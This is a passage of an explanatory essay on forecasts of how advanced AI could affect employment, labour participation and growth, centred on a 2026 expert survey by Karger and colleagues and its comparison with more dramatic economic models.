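Other forecasters have also revised their dates since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses several of them, including Kokotajlo's group, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but notes that there are many sceptics.

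Evidence about capability and evidence about jobs can therefore move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster used to give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and an 80 percent chance of causing mass unemployment if it did, for a combined probability of 16 percent. Low unemployment then lowers the second figure to 62 percent, as in the first table, but progress in AI raises the first to 50 percent. The combined probability is now 31 percent, nearly double what it was, even though the forecaster has become more optimistic about what AGI would do to jobs.

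### What economists forecast if AI advances rapidly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of expert opinion. Its respondents, questioned between October 2025 and February 2026, were 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average to complete it. The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030, and a capability counted only if AI could match people's cost and reliability.

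| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; wash dishes as fast as a person; drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, including all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers; help in any home or factory | 14% |

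In software, AI has probably already passed the slow scenario, since agents now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a week. Robots are much further behind.

Karger and colleagues then asked for economic forecasts, both overall and for each scenario. The table gives the economists' medians.

| | Recent level | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, slow progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
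| Participation rate | 62% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 52% | 45% |

Participation falls by 7 points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one, where the main cause is an ageing population. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points to AI. That is 60 percent of the decline in the rapid scenario, though their abstract says "roughly half". Among about 270 million adults, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

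Unemployment of 6 percent is well short of mass unemployment, but it would leave out most of the fall in employment, because economists expect people to leave the labour force rather than search for years. If 55 percent of adults are in the labour force and 6 percent of those are unemployed, about 52 percent of adults have a job, compared with 59 percent today. Economists also expect most households to be better off, with a median income in 2050 of $100,000 after inflation, up from about $81,000 in 2023. The people from AI companies and AI policy expected higher unemployment, at 8 percent in 2050 under rapid progress.

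The economists were also much less certain than their medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80 percent ran from about 45 to 65 percent participation. In the combined forecast, the chance of participation below 45 percent was about one in seven, and that would mean tens of millions of people had left the labour force.

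### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that experts disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and largely agree about what it would then do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts. For labor force participation in 2050, about 60 percent of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, and about 40 percent came from economists expecting different outcomes from the same level of AI. Disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.2 percent.

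An example shows how the last figure can be so small. Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55 percent under rapid progress and 59 percent otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 40 percent. Their overall forecasts are 58.6 and 57.4 percent, only 1.2 points apart. Two economists who agree on the chance of rapid progress but expect AI to affect participation differently could easily be 8 points apart.

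The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would have modest effects. If the first pair expected 20 percent participation under rapid progress, their overall forecasts would be nearly 12 points apart, so their disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. Cunningham's claim could still hold among people who expect AGI to transform the economy.

The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress fall in the same group. They also acknowledge that two people could imagine different machines under the label "rapid", though the written explanations suggest that most imagined something similar. Respondents to a later survey, from February 2026, thought rapid progress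 more likely but gave almost the same economic forecasts, which supports the main conclusion of Karger and colleagues.

### Modest forecasts and dramatic models

The economists expect much slower growth than the theoretical models predict. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent in the overall forecast. That would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050. The economy would grow by that much in about 16 months at the 18 percent annual rate that Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios eventually reach.

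The scenario paper from Anthropic allows a closer comparison, because it also covers 2030.

| For 2030 | Economists, rapid progress | Anthropic's extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Most mental and physical tasks | Mental tasks only, with no rapid progress in robotics |
| GDP growth | 3.3% a year, 2025–29 average | 15% a year by 2030 |
| Unemployment | 6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 52%, from 55.5% | 45%, from 60% |

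The extreme scenario has much larger effects even though its AI is less capable, and adoption can explain the gap. In Anthropic's scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economists in the survey expected that, under rapid progress, people would use generative AI in about 24 percent of working hours by then. Using AI as an assistant is also a much smaller change than handing work over to it.

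The economists have better grounds for their 2030 forecasts. AI that first reached the rapid level in 2029 would have had hardly any time to spread by then, and according to surveys, people used generative AI during only about 6 percent of working hours in mid-2026. The economists also cited the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out delays in adoption, so its dates are much less reliable than its account of what happens once firms adopt AI.

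Their forecasts for 2050 are harder to defend. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every paralegal and clerical worker, and by 2050 firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that could do most work as cheaply and reliably as people. Yet the economists expected white-collar workers to make up about 20 percent of the labour force, the same share as in 2025. Keeping that share from falling would take very strong laws or a strong preference for human workers. The superforecasters expected 16 percent, which seems more consistent with the scenario.

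Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data because the survey showed historical charts next to the questions. History is a good guide to how slowly firms adopt new tools, but it has no example of a machine that could do most jobs. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median for 2050 is probably too close to today's economy, and the one in seven chance of labor force participation below 45 percent deserves more attention than it gets.

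Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's leave out unemployment, and Anthropic's model includes it but stops in 2030. The theory therefore gives good reasons to expect AGI to have much larger effects than the economists forecast, but much weaker reasons to expect mass unemployment. The economists' answers don't settle what would happen under AGI either, because even in the rapid scenario people are still better than machines at some tasks.
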